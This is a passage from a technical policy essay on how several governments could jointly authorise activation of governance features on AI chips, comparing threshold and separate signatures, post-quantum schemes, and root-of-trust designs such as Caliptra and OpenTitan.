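Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Suppose the three parties each secretly choose a line: 5 + 2x, 9 + x and 14 + 4x. Each sends the value of its line at x = 1 to the first party, at x = 2 to the second and at x = 3 to the third. The first party adds the 7 from its own line to the 10 and 18 it receives from the others and gets 35, which leaves a remainder of 1.

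This is the same share as before. The three lines add up to 28 + 7x, and 28 leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. The parties hold shares of a key that no one has chosen or seen.

The parties also need the public key and a way to catch anyone who sends out inconsistent values. For both purposes, each party publishes commitments to the numbers in its line. In an elliptic-curve scheme, a commitment is a fixed point on the curve multiplied by the secret number. This multiplication is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse with existing computers. The other parties can check the values they received against the commitments, and the sum of the commitments to 5, 9 and 14 is the public key.

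FROST is a protocol for signing with such shares. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it in RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. An ordinary Schnorr signature consists of a commitment to a nonce (a random number that the signer uses only once) and a response. The response equals the nonce plus the product of the private key and a challenge, which is a hash of the commitment, the public key and the message. FROST lets k signers build this response from pieces.

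1. **Commitments.** Each signer picks two secret nonces and sends commitments to them to a coordinator.
2. **Signature shares.** The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. From these each signer computes the challenge and a number of its own called a binding factor. Its signature share is its first nonce, plus its second nonce times the binding factor, plus its key share times a weight times the challenge.
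3. **Combination.** The coordinator adds up the signature shares. The sum, together with the combined commitment, is an ordinary Schnorr signature.

The weights depend only on which signers take part. For the first and third parties in the example, they are 10 and 8, and 10 × 1 + 8 × 15 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. The weighted shares add up to the key, but nobody computes that sum separately.

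Suppose the first party's nonces are 1 and 2, the third party's are 3 and 2, their binding factors are 2 and 3, and the challenge is 4. The first party computes 1 + 2 × 2 + 10 × 1 × 4 = 45 and sends the remainder after division by 17, which is 11. The third party computes 3 + 2 × 3 + 8 × 15 × 4 = 489 and sends 13. These add up to 24, which reduces to 7. A single signer with the key 11 and the combined nonce, 5 + 9 = 14, would have computed 14 + 11 × 4 = 58, which also reduces to 7. The two signatures are identical, so a chip built to check one ordinary signature needs no change.

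The binding factor ties each signer's nonces to one message and one list of commitments, which blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes of this kind. The coordinator never learns anything secret, and even a corrupt coordinator working with k−1 signers can't forge a signature. But the coordinator can make a signing attempt fail by refusing to do its job, and so can any signer who sends a commitment and then sends a faulty share or none at all. The coordinator can trace a faulty share to its sender and start again with a different set of signers. Connolly and colleagues point to ROAST, a wrapper protocol designed to produce a signature despite such behaviour.

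Signers have to delete their nonces after use. If a signer uses the same nonces for several messages, other participants can work out its key share. Restoring a signing device from a backup that still contains old nonces would therefore be dangerous.

RFC 9591 also leaves key generation out of its scope. It describes generation by a trusted dealer in an appendix and mentions distributed generation as the alternative. Treaty members would probably not accept a dealer, so they would need a second specification and a second security review for key generation, the step that determines whether the whole key ever exists in one place.

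### Giving the shares to new holders

Signers can replace their shares without changing the public key. Suppose the three parties jointly generate another line whose value at x = 0 is 0, such as 5x, and each adds its point on that line to its old share. The new shares are 6, 1 and 13. They lie on the line 11 + 12x, which still gives 11 at x = 0. Old and new shares do not work together. For example, combining the first party's old share with the third party's new one gives 12 instead of 11. A thief who steals one share before the change and another after it therefore cannot combine them to recover the private key.

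To bring in new holders, each of k current holders multiplies its share by its weight and splits the result among the new holders with a fresh polynomial. Each new holder adds up the pieces it receives to form its new share. The new group can have a different size and threshold. Firms that guard digital assets for banks already use distributed key generation and regularly change the shares, according to IPTF, an Ethereum project that documents designs for financial institutions.

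This procedure doesn't disable the old shares, so their holders have to destroy them. The first and third parties' old shares, 1 and 15, still give 11. Former signers who kept enough old shares could produce a valid activation message years after leaving. Nobody can verify that a share has no surviving copy, but not every holder has to be honest. If a blocking group (three signers in a 3-of-5 scheme) erases its old shares, at most k−1 remain, which is too few to sign. Reissuing therefore works well when one signer leaves and the rest still cooperate, but poorly when a treaty breaks up and a quorum of former members leaves together.

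### How the schemes compare

The figures below are for a 3-of-5 rule with Ed25519 signatures.

| | Separate signatures | Key put back together to sign | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public keys for the chip to trust | Five (160 bytes) | One (32 bytes) | One (32 bytes) |
| Signatures in the message | Three (192 bytes) | One (64 bytes) | One (64 bytes) |
| Must signers be online together? | No | Their shares must meet on one machine | They must answer two rounds of messages |
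| Replacing a signer | Every chip needs a new list | New shares; chips stay as they are | New shares; chips stay as they are |
| Evidence of who signed | In the message itself | None in the signature | None in the signature |
| Different thresholds for different commands | One list serves all | A separate key for each | A separate key for each |

These size differences hardly matter for a chip in a data centre. If fixed storage is scarce, the chip can store a 32-byte hash of the list of keys, and the message can carry the keys themselves.

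Evidence of who signed matters more. A multisignature lets anyone check which signers approved, even years later, while a threshold signature doesn't reveal which quorum produced it. Participants can keep records of a FROST session, and IPTF includes an audit log in its custody design, but somebody has to run that log honestly. Some governments may prefer a signature that doesn't name them, because it could help them avoid retaliation for approving an activation against a powerful neighbour, or at least an awkward debate at home. But owners of the affected chips would then have no one to hold accountable for the decision.

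A buyer can also check more about a multisignature in advance. The list of public keys is open to inspection, and each signer can prove that it controls its own key by signing a test message. A single public key looks the same whether five governments generated it together or one company made it on a laptop. The buyer has to trust the account of how the key came about. (Ronin's nine validators are a reminder that a list of keys is no guarantee either.)

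Threshold signatures also protect the list of signers less well. Designers may want to require more signatures to change the list than to activate a feature. A chip can enforce this if it counts separate signatures, but not if it checks a threshold signature, because any k holders of key shares can reissue the shares to whomever they like without sending the chip anything.

### Designing for quantum computers

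The security of Ed25519, FROST, ECDSA and RSA depends on mathematical problems that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one yet, but an AI chip may be used for years, and its designers can't easily change a public key fixed in its root of trust. An attacker with such a computer could calculate the private key from the public key, then activate or disable features on every chip that still trusts that public key.

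Splitting the key does not protect against a quantum attacker, who can compute the private key from the public key without obtaining any shares. Requiring three separate elliptic-curve signatures would only make the attacker repeat the calculation three times. Connolly and colleagues state that FROST does not aim to provide post-quantum security. IPTF rates the quantum risk to threshold custody as high and recommends moving to post-quantum schemes.

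The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised several signature schemes that should resist quantum attack. ML-DSA, the general-purpose one, relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. At its lowest security level, ML-DSA-44, a public key takes about 1.3 kB and a signature 2.4 kB. At the next level, ML-DSA-65, a signature takes about 3.3 kB. A 3-of-5 multisignature with ML-DSA-44 would need about 6.6 kB of public keys and 7.3 kB of signatures, which is about 40 times the Ed25519 figures but still smaller than a typical photograph. In *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, Celi, del Pino and colleagues found that checking a signature takes about 0.03 milliseconds on a laptop.

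LMS is older and relies only on hash functions. In a common configuration, the signer picks 34 secret numbers and hashes each one 255 times in a row, forming 34 chains. The public key depends on the chains' end values. To sign, the signer writes the hash of the message as 32 digits between 0 and 255, adds two checksum digits, and for each digit releases the matching secret hashed that many times. The chip completes each chain and checks that it reaches the right end value. A forger could raise a message digit by hashing further along its chain, but this would lower the checksum, so the forger would also have to lower at least one checksum digit, which requires reversing the hash.

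Each set of secrets can safely sign only one message, because a second signature reveals more points on the chains and a forger could combine the points from both. LMS therefore joins many one-time keys in a tree of hashes under one 56-byte public key. With 1,024 one-time keys, a signature takes 1,452 bytes: 34 chain values, a random number and 10 hashes from the tree, at 32 bytes each, plus 12 bytes of labels. *Additional Parameter sets for HSS/LMS Hash-Based Signatures* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2023) proposes further settings with 24-byte hashes, which would reduce signatures from the same tree to about 900 bytes.

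An LMS signer must never lose track of which one-time keys it has used. But a hard drive may keep a counter update in temporary memory and lose it in a power cut, even if the software ordered the drive to save it, according to PQShield's *Deploying hash-based signatures with IETF guidance*. NIST's 2020 rules for LMS, Special Publication 800-208, therefore require a purpose-designed hardware security module and forbid the key and the counter from leaving it.

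The ban on copying means that an LMS key in one module has no backup and can't be reconstructed from shares stored elsewhere. This would be a serious concern with a lone signer, but under k-of-n the other signers serve as the backup. If one module in a 3-of-5 multisignature fails, four signers remain.

The rules in SP 800-208 may soon change. *Update on SP 800-208* (Moody, 2024) announced that NIST plans to revise the publication after feedback from users. The abstract of a conference talk, *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (ICMC, April 2026), acknowledges that some of the limits make these signatures much less practical and says the revision is under way.

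### Threshold versions of post-quantum schemes

A multisignature works with either scheme today, since each signer signs as usual. Producing one ML-DSA signature from shares of the key is much harder. As in Schnorr, the response in ML-DSA is a random mask plus the secret times a challenge, but its numbers have to stay small. Some responses would reveal information about the secret, so the signer discards them and tries again. A group has to do the same without revealing the rejected attempts to its members.

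The scheme by Celi and colleagues produces signatures that pass an ordinary ML-DSA check. Each signer tests its own part of the response and reveals it only if doing so is safe. A second test checks that the sum of the parts is within ML-DSA's size limits. An attempt takes three rounds of messages and succeeds at least half the time. With six signers on machines in Taipei, Virginia, London and Seoul, one attempt took about 0.66 seconds.

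The scheme makes the private key the sum of several small secrets instead of using Shamir's method, whose weights would make the numbers too large. There is one secret for each of the smallest possible blocking groups, and every member of the group holds a copy. Under 2-of-3 there are three secrets, each with two holders. Any one signer lacks one of them, but any two signers together have all three. The number of secrets grows fast, to 10 under 3-of-5 and 70 under 5-of-8.

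This is why the published settings stop at six signers. Under 3-of-5, each signer sends about 74 kB per attempt. At the most demanding threshold, that rises to about 6 MB with seven signers and about 70 MB with eight, although 3-of-8 needs only 300 kB. Celi and colleagues have in mind web servers and digital wallets that sign constantly. For them, the limit of six is more a matter of convenience than of feasibility. A treaty body that signs an activation message once in several years could easily send 70 MB per signer.

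The scheme supports distributed key generation and can split an existing ML-DSA key. Splitting an existing key reduces security by 7 to 12 bits, so an attack could require up to about 4,000 times less computation. Splitting might suit chips that already accept signatures made with one manufacturer's ML-DSA key, but the other parties would have to trust the manufacturer to erase the original key.

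Silence Laboratories' *Pebble*, an announcement of a rival product, criticizes the security proof for relying on a few assumptions and heuristics. Celi and colleagues do call one of their bounds heuristic, but they expect only a small loss if it is wrong. Kondi, Lapiha and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Pebble* by drawing their random numbers from a more traditional distribution.

Other schemes allow more signers but have drawbacks. One that Celi and colleagues use for comparison has no party limit, but it needs between 23 and 79 rounds of messages, not counting preparation. It also assumes that most of the participating signers are honest, so it needs five participants to withstand two corrupt signers, while Celi and colleagues' scheme needs three. Describing such a scheme as "3-of-5" therefore doesn't specify how many corrupt signers it tolerates.

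TALUS shows how unsettled this work is. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) claims a threshold ML-DSA for any number of parties that needs only one or two rounds to sign. A related preprint, *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), reports signing times under 0.2 seconds with 32 signers. *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, July 2026) then showed that anyone watching the key generation could compute the shares of the main secret. TALUS published a kind of commitment that is safe in elliptic-curve schemes but can be reversed with ordinary algebra in ML-DSA. Niot co-authored the competing scheme by Celi and colleagues, which gave him a reason to look for faults but has no bearing on whether the attack is mathematically correct.

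A month later, *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, 2026) broke the fourth version. A corrupt coordinator working with k−1 signers could get two different quorums to use the same mask on two messages. Subtracting one response from the other cancels the mask and exposes the secret. In a revised paper, Kao and Chang acknowledge that some leakage is unavoidable in their design and require a new key after about 16,000 signatures. That would be more than enough for activation messages, but signing a separate licence for each of a million chips would exceed that limit in the first batch, unless one signature covered many licences.

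LMS also has a threshold version. In *Haystack*, Kelsey, Lucks and Lang (2026) split an LMS key so that k of n trustees can produce an ordinary LMS signature. The trustees can use devices as simple as smartcards, and Kelsey and colleagues argue that splitting the key also eases the counting problem, because many devices would have to fail at once before the group reused a one-time key. But the method needs a trusted dealer and several gigabytes of public reference data. The dealer knows the whole key at the start, which defeats the purpose of splitting it when the signers are rival states. *Hash-Based Signatures for Bitcoin's Post-Quantum Future*, a post to Bitcoin developers, similarly concludes that schemes of this kind either gain little over plain separate signatures or require a dealer.

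NIST is collecting proposals in all these areas. It issued the final version of its call, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (IR 8214C; Brandão and Peralta, 2026), in January. Teams first present previews, then submit full packages with a specification, open-source code and test results for public analysis. By mid-October 2026, NIST had held all three rounds of previews and listed 60 write-ups, including FROST, Haystack, TALUS and Mithril (Celi and colleagues' scheme), but had not confirmed a deadline for the packages. The Mithril and TALUS teams have declared that patents may apply.

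The call is meant to produce reference material, so being listed is not an endorsement, as the attacks on TALUS show. Designers who must finalize a chip's signature check in 2027 can't count on an approved threshold version of ML-DSA by then. But they don't have to wait for one, because Mithril's signatures pass the standard check and a chip with an ordinary ML-DSA verifier could accept them later.

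### Matching the scheme to the case

Separate signatures from each party are the best choice for activation messages. There are few signers and the messages are rare, so signature size and speed hardly matter. Governments that distrust each other also benefit from generating their own keys and from having evidence of how each one voted. The signatures should be post-quantum. LMS suits this job well because a key that can sign 1,024 messages would far outlast any chip, and the scheme's security depends only on hash functions. ML-DSA is easier to operate because signers do not have to track how many signatures they have made. Cautious designers could require both from each signer, so that a flaw in one scheme would not be enough to forge an approval.

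ML-DSA is the better choice for licence renewals because signers may have to produce very large numbers of signatures on a schedule. An LMS key would either run out of signatures or become risky to use, since an error in its counter could reuse a one-time key and let an attacker forge signatures.

A threshold signature makes sense where the chip can trust only one key, as with hardware already in the field, or where a group's membership changes often. For example, a bloc of smaller states acting as one approver could hold shares of a single key and reissue them as governments join and leave, while the chip counts the bloc as one signer among several. The bloc could use FROST now for chips whose keys can later switch to a post-quantum scheme. For chips that can't switch, a bloc of up to six members could use Mithril once independent reviewers have examined it for longer. A larger bloc would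 do better to vote by ordinary means and entrust its key to a few members.

Reassembling a split key is hard to justify for routine signing. Its proper use is to recover one signer's own key from a backup, when that signer already controls every machine involved.

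## Building the approval check into the chip

When three of five governments have signed an activation message with their own keys, the chip must determine by itself whether those signatures are enough. Its root of trust finds the signers' public keys, checks each signature, counts the distinct signers with valid signatures, compares the message's version and dates with its own records, and stores the new state. The most likely attacker is often the chip's owner, who has physical possession of the machine and may want to keep the feature off.

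### Where the chip finds the signers' keys

Designers can store the keys in mask read-only memory or in fuses. Mask memory is part of the circuit pattern, so every chip made from the same masks carries the same keys, and nobody can change them later. Fuses start out blank, and a factory burns the keys into them after the silicon is finished. Aarne and Petrie assume that the signers' keys are added when the device is assembled, which suggests they have fuses in mind.

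Keys stored in fuses are more flexible than keys in mask memory, but harder for a buyer to verify. A buyer can check the mask memory of a whole production run by taking a few chips apart and examining them under a microscope. With fuses, a dishonest factory could burn the agreed keys into most chips and its own key into the rest, so the buyer would need evidence from every chip of which keys it holds.

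Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, stores a hash of its manufacturer's keys instead of the keys themselves. In version 2.1 of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, the fuses hold a 384-bit hash and each firmware package includes a list of keys. The chip hashes the list and won't start if the result doesn't match the hash in the fuses. A list of treaty signers could be checked the same way, but the hash must also cover the thresholds. Otherwise an attacker could present the genuine list with a threshold of one.

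The chip then copies the keys into working memory, where a fault could alter them. According to *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, which documents OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, the start-up code must check a hash over all the key slots after loading them and before using any key. The next stage of code must lock the interface that writes to the permanent memory that holds the keys, so that malicious software can't use it to disable the chip.

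### Counting approvals

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for their k-of-n check. The program takes four inputs: the new firmware, a set of signatures labelled with signers' names, a list that matches names to public keys, and the threshold k. It hashes the firmware and approves it once it has found valid signatures on that hash for k different names on the list.

The program's basic count of signers is correct. With a list of A to E and a threshold of three, it refuses if it receives two signatures from A, one from B and one from an outsider, because only two listed parties have signed. It also records only valid signatures, so nobody can use up C's vote by submitting a bad signature in C's name.

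If the list contains the same public key under two names, the holder of that key can sign once and attach the signature under both names, and the program will count two votes. Counting distinct public keys instead of names would fix this, but it would not detect a party that holds several different keys, as Sky Mavis did on the Ronin bridge.

The program doesn't check the threshold either. If an update mistakenly set it to six for a list of five signers, the chip would refuse every later update, including one to fix the mistake. If the threshold were zero, one valid signature would be enough. Petrie and Aarne intend updates to be able to change the signers and the voting rules, so the chip should reject any update that sets an impossible or dangerously low threshold.

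The signatures cover only the hash of the firmware, which leaves two more weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne want parameter changes to require fewer signers than a replacement of the whole system. If the chip relied on an unsigned label to distinguish the two, an attacker could relabel a full replacement as a parameter change. The signatures also never expire. Suppose A and B sign an update in 2027, but no third signer agrees. If C signs the same file in 2031, the update passes, even if A and B have since changed their minds.

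These problems are fixable. Petrie and Aarne note that the authorisation logic can include more complex rules. In most of the fixes, the signers approve a structured message instead of a bare file.

Physical attacks need a different remedy. In a voltage glitch, an attacker loads unauthorised firmware and disturbs the power just as the chip checks the signature, which can make the check pass. Requiring three signatures adds little protection if the program ends in a single yes-or-no comparison, because the attacker can target that comparison. Petrie and Aarne mention repeating important steps so that the chip can detect inconsistent results. Caliptra's ML-DSA check also returns success and failure as two 32-bit patterns that differ in every bit, so one flipped bit can't turn a failure into a success.

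### The fields of an activation message

An activation message needs at least the following fields, all of them covered by every signature.

| Field | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Command, feature and settings | Someone uses signatures for metering to switch on licensing, or changes the metering limit |
| Chips covered | An approval meant for one batch takes effect on every chip |
| Version number | The owner replays an old "off" command after a newer "on" command |
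| Validity period | Someone completes a quorum years later with signatures from a different situation |
| Signer-list version | A chip applies its current list and threshold to a message that signers approved under other rules |

The last field doesn't protect a chip that never received the new list of signers. That chip will still accept a message from a quorum of former signers if the message carries the old list's number.

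*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a licence for existing chips that already includes some of these fields. Each licence names one chip, carries an identifier that must be higher than any the chip has used before, and grants a number of clock cycles. Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in about six days.

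An expiry date is useful only if the chip can determine the current date. Petrie and Aarne would use either a secure clock or a counter of clock cycles. The counter measures use instead of time, so an owner can stretch a licence by secretly leaving the chip idle. The counter also can't show whether an activation message is four years old. Without a trustworthy clock, signers could cancel an unused message only by getting a higher-numbered one to the chip first.

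A chip can also guard against the reuse of old messages by generating a random number, called a nonce, that the next message must include. OpenTitan's draft ownership-transfer protocol requires a 64-bit nonce in each command that changes a chip's owner or settings, and the chip generates a new nonce after each success. This works well for one chip, but to activate a feature on a million chips, each signer would have to approve a million different nonces. With a version number, one message can work for all of them.

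Version numbers don't prevent signers from approving two contradictory messages with the same number. Any two quorums under a k-of-n rule share at least 2k−n signers. Under 3-of-5 this is one signer, so one party willing to sign both messages can be enough. Under 4-of-5, at least three would have to sign both. Aarne and Petrie worry about a similar trick in which all the signers approve a stricter update, and then a few of them secretly extend the old version for use in their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that the update existed. As one remedy, they suggest keeping each signer's key in a device that numbers whatever it signs and will not sign conflicting messages, though they leave the details to further research.

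### Recording the new state

If the chip recorded activation in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the memory before activation and restore it afterward, erasing the record. Signing the record would not prevent this, because the old record's signature would still be valid. Preventing this kind of rollback requires a record that can't be reversed, such as a row of fuses.

A row of fuses can also make activation reversible. If the chip burned one fuse for each accepted command, an odd number of burned fuses could mean "on" and an even number "off". Twenty fuses would allow ten activations and ten deactivations. The chip would have to block all other writes to the row, because an owner who burned one extra fuse could switch the feature off.

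Fuses are scarce, and Petrie guesses that an existing chip may have tens or hundreds of unused bits. Caliptra sets aside 128 bits for its firmware's security version. At one bit per increase, these would last 32 years with quarterly increases, but only about 21 hours at the ten-minute pace that Dalrymple wants for emergencies. Frequent policy changes would therefore need rewritable memory inside the protected part of the chip, with fuses reserved for activation, changes of signers and the minimum firmware version. Caliptra also has a fuse that disables version checking. Under joint control, nobody should be able to burn that fuse after the chip leaves the factory.

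An owner might also keep the feature dormant by stopping the chip from recording the activation message. Writing to antifuses, a common type of one-time memory, requires a high-voltage source that the owner may be able to disable. A chip that has verified an activation message but can't record it should therefore stop working until it can.

A power cut halfway through a change could leave the chip in a mixed state. OpenTitan keeps two copies of the owner's settings, and during an update one holds the current settings and the other holds the proposed ones. The proposed settings become final only after the chip successfully starts new firmware under them and receives a signed activation command. An AI chip could test a governance feature the same way before burning a fuse.

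Aarne and Petrie point out that without rollback protection, a state could prove that its chips had installed a new rule and then return to the old one. But the protection might also lead a state to delay its own update until the others had installed theirs and could not go back. A start date in the message could reduce the advantage of waiting, since chips that had already received the message could all switch on the same day.

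### The manufacturer's firmware key

These checks are ineffective if anyone holding the manufacturer's ordinary firmware key can replace the code that performs them. Petrie's 2024 design has this weakness because it stores the regulator's public key in firmware protected by the manufacturer's signature. He suggests that several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, might have to sign each licence, but the manufacturer could still sign new firmware that contained a different regulator's key or no check at all. He recognises that a thief with the manufacturer's key could make modified firmware look legitimate, and that a corrupt employee could introduce a backdoor.

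One solution is to put the check in mask read-only memory, where no firmware update can change it. A mistake in the code that counts signatures could then never be fixed on that chip. Another solution is to require a quorum of signers for any firmware that contains the check, as flexHEG does. The signers would then have to approve every security fix to that code, which is a good reason to keep it small and separate from the firmware that the manufacturer updates on its own.

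Requiring several signatures is not enough unless separate hardware checks them. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia graphics chip contains 10 to 40 small processors for management and security. Some of them run the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything in the chip, including the memory controllers. If the manufacturer's firmware on such a processor could write to the register that switches metering on, the manufacturer could activate metering without an activation message. Only the root of trust should be able to write to that register.

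Even then, a manufacturer could write ordinary firmware that does what the dormant feature would do. Petrie estimates that a firmware-only version of Offline Licensing would take about three months to demonstrate and six to make more robust. A government that could not assemble a quorum might order the manufacturer to release such firmware. Owners could refuse the update, but Petrie suggests making warranties or easier access to future chips conditional on accepting it.

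To close this route, the chip would have to require an outside signature on any firmware that could stop it or report on its use. Requiring a full quorum every time would slow down routine fixes. A reasonable compromise would be to require the manufacturer's signature plus one from any of several independent bodies beyond the reach of the manufacturer's home government. With five such bodies, at least one would almost always be available. The co-signer would need to inspect the code, because signing it on trust would add no protection.

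A production chip with Caliptra can unlock one of eight debugging levels after it issues a random challenge and receives an authorisation token. If debugging lets someone change protected memory, whoever can authorise it can bypass the quorum. The real threshold for activation is therefore the size of the smallest group that can activate the feature by any route, including firmware, debugging, factory equipment and changes to the signer list.

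### What Caliptra and OpenTitan already do

Caliptra comes closest to joint approval, since the manufacturer and the owner both sign the same header in its firmware package. Each provides an elliptic-curve signature and a post-quantum signature (either LMS or ML-DSA). The header contains a hash of the table of contents, which contains a hash of each piece of firmware, so signing the header covers the whole package.

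But this arrangement has two fixed roles and can't implement a rule such as requiring three of five signatures. Caliptra supports several manufacturer keys: four elliptic-curve keys, plus either 32 LMS keys or four ML-DSA keys. Only one key of each type is active at a time, and fuses record which ones the manufacturer has revoked. The extra keys are therefore replacements for one signer's key and don't add signers. The owner is usually whoever runs the machine, such as a cloud company, whose signature can't substitute for a regulator's.

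A treaty body could take over the owner's role and sign with a threshold key. The chip would then require approval from both the manufacturer and a quorum of the body's members, with little change to its design. This would also give the manufacturer a veto, and the data centre would lose its power to approve the firmware on its own machines.

OpenTitan checks signatures in stages. Its *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes a hybrid check with ECDSA and SLH-DSA, a post-quantum scheme based on hashes. Using two schemes guards against a flaw in either one, but it doesn't add a second decision-maker. In later stages, the owner signs the bootloader and the core of the operating system. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, a new owner's keys need endorsement from only one party, either the chip's creator or the current owner.

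The draft protocol gives the owner separate keys for approving settings, unlocking the chip, activating new settings and signing applications. It suggests keeping the most valuable of these, the owner key, in an offline security module that several people must unlock together. That quorum is outside the chip, which receives one ordinary signature and can't verify how many people approved it.

The draft also has a useful model for rollback protection. In one mode, a chip accepts new settings only if the same owner signed them and their version number is higher. A second mode also lets the owner unlock the chip and install a lower version. A jointly controlled chip would have to leave out this option or require as many signatures for it as for switching the governance feature off.

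Neither project counts approvals from a list of signers. Adding a counting loop would be easy, but protecting the list and the activation record from the manufacturer and the owner would be harder, because both projects were designed to serve those two parties.

### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes replacing the single check with thousands of small ones. Each "security block" controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. The block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on. To get more, it generates a random 128-bit nonce and waits for a licence signed for that nonce. The allowance falls with each operation, and when it reaches zero, the block stops working. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

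Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need fewer than 400 million, which is less than 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Requiring signatures from any three of five parties would add few transistors, because a block could check the three signatures in turn with the same circuit. Storing five public keys instead of one would take perhaps another thousand transistors per block.

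Signing would be a far greater burden. Petrie's estimate of 36 trillion licences corresponds to 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, renewed twice a day for five years. Each participating signer would have to produce about 230,000 signatures a second. No government could consider each one, so an automated server would have to hold the key. Alternatively, one signature could cover the hashes of a whole batch of nonces, and each block would then check a chain of about 34 hashes to confirm that its own nonce was in the batch.

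The paper discusses joint control only briefly, mentioning a quorum as protection against key theft and as a direction for future work. Who authorises chips is outside its scope. It specifies that the public key or keys should be in mask read-only memory rather than antifuses, which a factory could misconfigure by accident or on purpose.

With keys fixed in this way, nobody can replace a signer on an existing chip. If a government left the treaty, new masks could remove its key from future chips, but existing chips would accept its signature for as long as they ran. If three of the five signers lost their keys, every chip would stop once its allowance ran out or it lost power. Each signer could use its permanent key only to approve a replaceable working key, which would limit the damage from theft, but the group still couldn't remove a signer. With a single threshold key, the group could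 reissue the key's shares, although former members might keep their old ones. The blocks could also read the signer list from protected memory that a quorum can update, but then they would all depend on that memory.

Petrie recommends mixing several types of block so that one cryptographic flaw can't defeat them all. Some would use secret keys shared between the chip and the authoriser, and others a large shared secret with no cryptography. Both types are poor choices for rival governments, because whoever programs the secrets at the factory could copy them and issue licences alone.

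The design also isn't dormant, because a new chip needs a licence from the start. A dormant version would need a record that makes the blocks ignore their allowance until activation. If all the blocks read one shared record, an attacker could focus on tampering with it. If each block had its own, the chip would have to update 10,000 records reliably during activation. Ansari raises the separate concern that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie had already argued in 2025 that most of the common circuit-editing tools are too coarse for the features of advanced chips, and that an attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits per chip.

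### Permanent activation and permanent limits

Burning one fuse could make activation permanent, so that neither the owner nor a later quorum under political pressure could undo it. This might be acceptable for attestation, which burdens the owner relatively little. It would be reckless for licensing, because chips would depend on the signers forever, even if the treaty collapsed.

Reversible activation is safer for licensing, provided that switching the feature off takes enough signatures. Activation could also expire after a set period, such as two years, unless a quorum renewed it. On expiry, the feature would become dormant again and the chips would keep working. A mistaken activation would then end without a vote, but opponents could also end a justified one by refusing to renew it.

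Chip buyers may want assurance that no quorum can ever do certain things. Petrie and Aarne write that designers would need to make part of the rule-checking logic unmodifiable by any update to provide that assurance. One option is a baseline ruleset that the signers can't revoke. However, if someone finds a security flaw in the fixed part, the signers can't repair it without the users' cooperation.

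Permanent limits work best when the chip only has to compare values. In an older copy of OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, an endorsement can list the fuse settings a device must have before it accepts a new owner's keys. These restrictions still apply after later changes of ownership. An AI chip could similarly refuse any metering limit below a fixed number of operations, or any licence shorter than 30 days.

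Aarne and Petrie doubt that limits like these can capture what states care about most, which is that future rules will not be designed to favour or disadvantage particular countries. Aarne and Petrie find this difficult to express precisely enough for a machine. For example, a chip could reject activation messages that list individual serial numbers and accept only those that cover a whole chip model. The signers could not then single out one country's chips by number, but they could still activate licensing on a model sold mainly in that country.

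They also think rules about future rules would be technically hard to implement. Part of the difficulty is that, by Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's code how it will behave in every case. Petrie and Aarne mention the theorem as a possible obstacle to checking AI workloads in advance, and it applies equally to a chip checking new firmware. A chip can verify that a number stays within bounds, but it can't reliably verify that an arbitrary new program will stay within a promised limit. Permanent limits are therefore more credible if the signers can change only parameters and never the program that interprets them.

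Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive, might be a more feasible limit. The signers could create one by not forcing updates, since users would install only those that gave them more freedom. But then nobody could make users fix a flaw in the original firmware. The signers also could not start with loose rules and tighten them as evidence of danger emerged, or add new kinds of enforcement later.

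A strict ratchet, which would let updates loosen restrictions but never tighten them, would rule out dormant features, because switching one on adds a restriction. The ratchet would have to begin after activation, for instance by letting a metering limit rise but never fall. Even then, when a rule has two parts, it can be unclear whether an update loosens it. If an update raised the permitted computation tenfold but halved the permitted cluster size, some owners would gain and others would lose. The chip could avoid this problem by rejecting any update that tightened either limit.

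Aarne and Petrie describe one situation that might suit a ratchet, where a chip's rules can only be loosened. After a major AI incident, governments might agree that the danger was real but not how far it extended. New chips could start with a ban on all workloads above a moderate size, and the signers could add exceptions as they learned which were safe. The first chips would go to data centres that ran approved AI models, and research would move to the new chips later, after a general pause. Progress in algorithms could still make computations below the original limit dangerous, and the signers would have no way to lower the limit.

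## Creating, keeping and replacing the keys

A chip can't distinguish three signatures from governments that approved a message from three made by a thief who copied their private keys. Each signer therefore has to keep its private key safe, and for a long time. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Older chips can then move to other work. If designers fix the signers' keys in 2027 and a factory builds the chip until 2030, the signers could still be guarding their private keys well into the 2030s.

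### The internet's root key

The root key of the Domain Name System (DNS) is the best-documented precedent for guarding a chip signer's key, because the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) publishes its procedures for managing it. DNS translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a resolver (a server that looks up names for users) can detect a forged answer. Each level of the system signs for the keys of the level below, and resolvers trust one key at the top, the root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, has been responsible for this key since 2010 as part of the IANA functions, which an affiliate now carries out.

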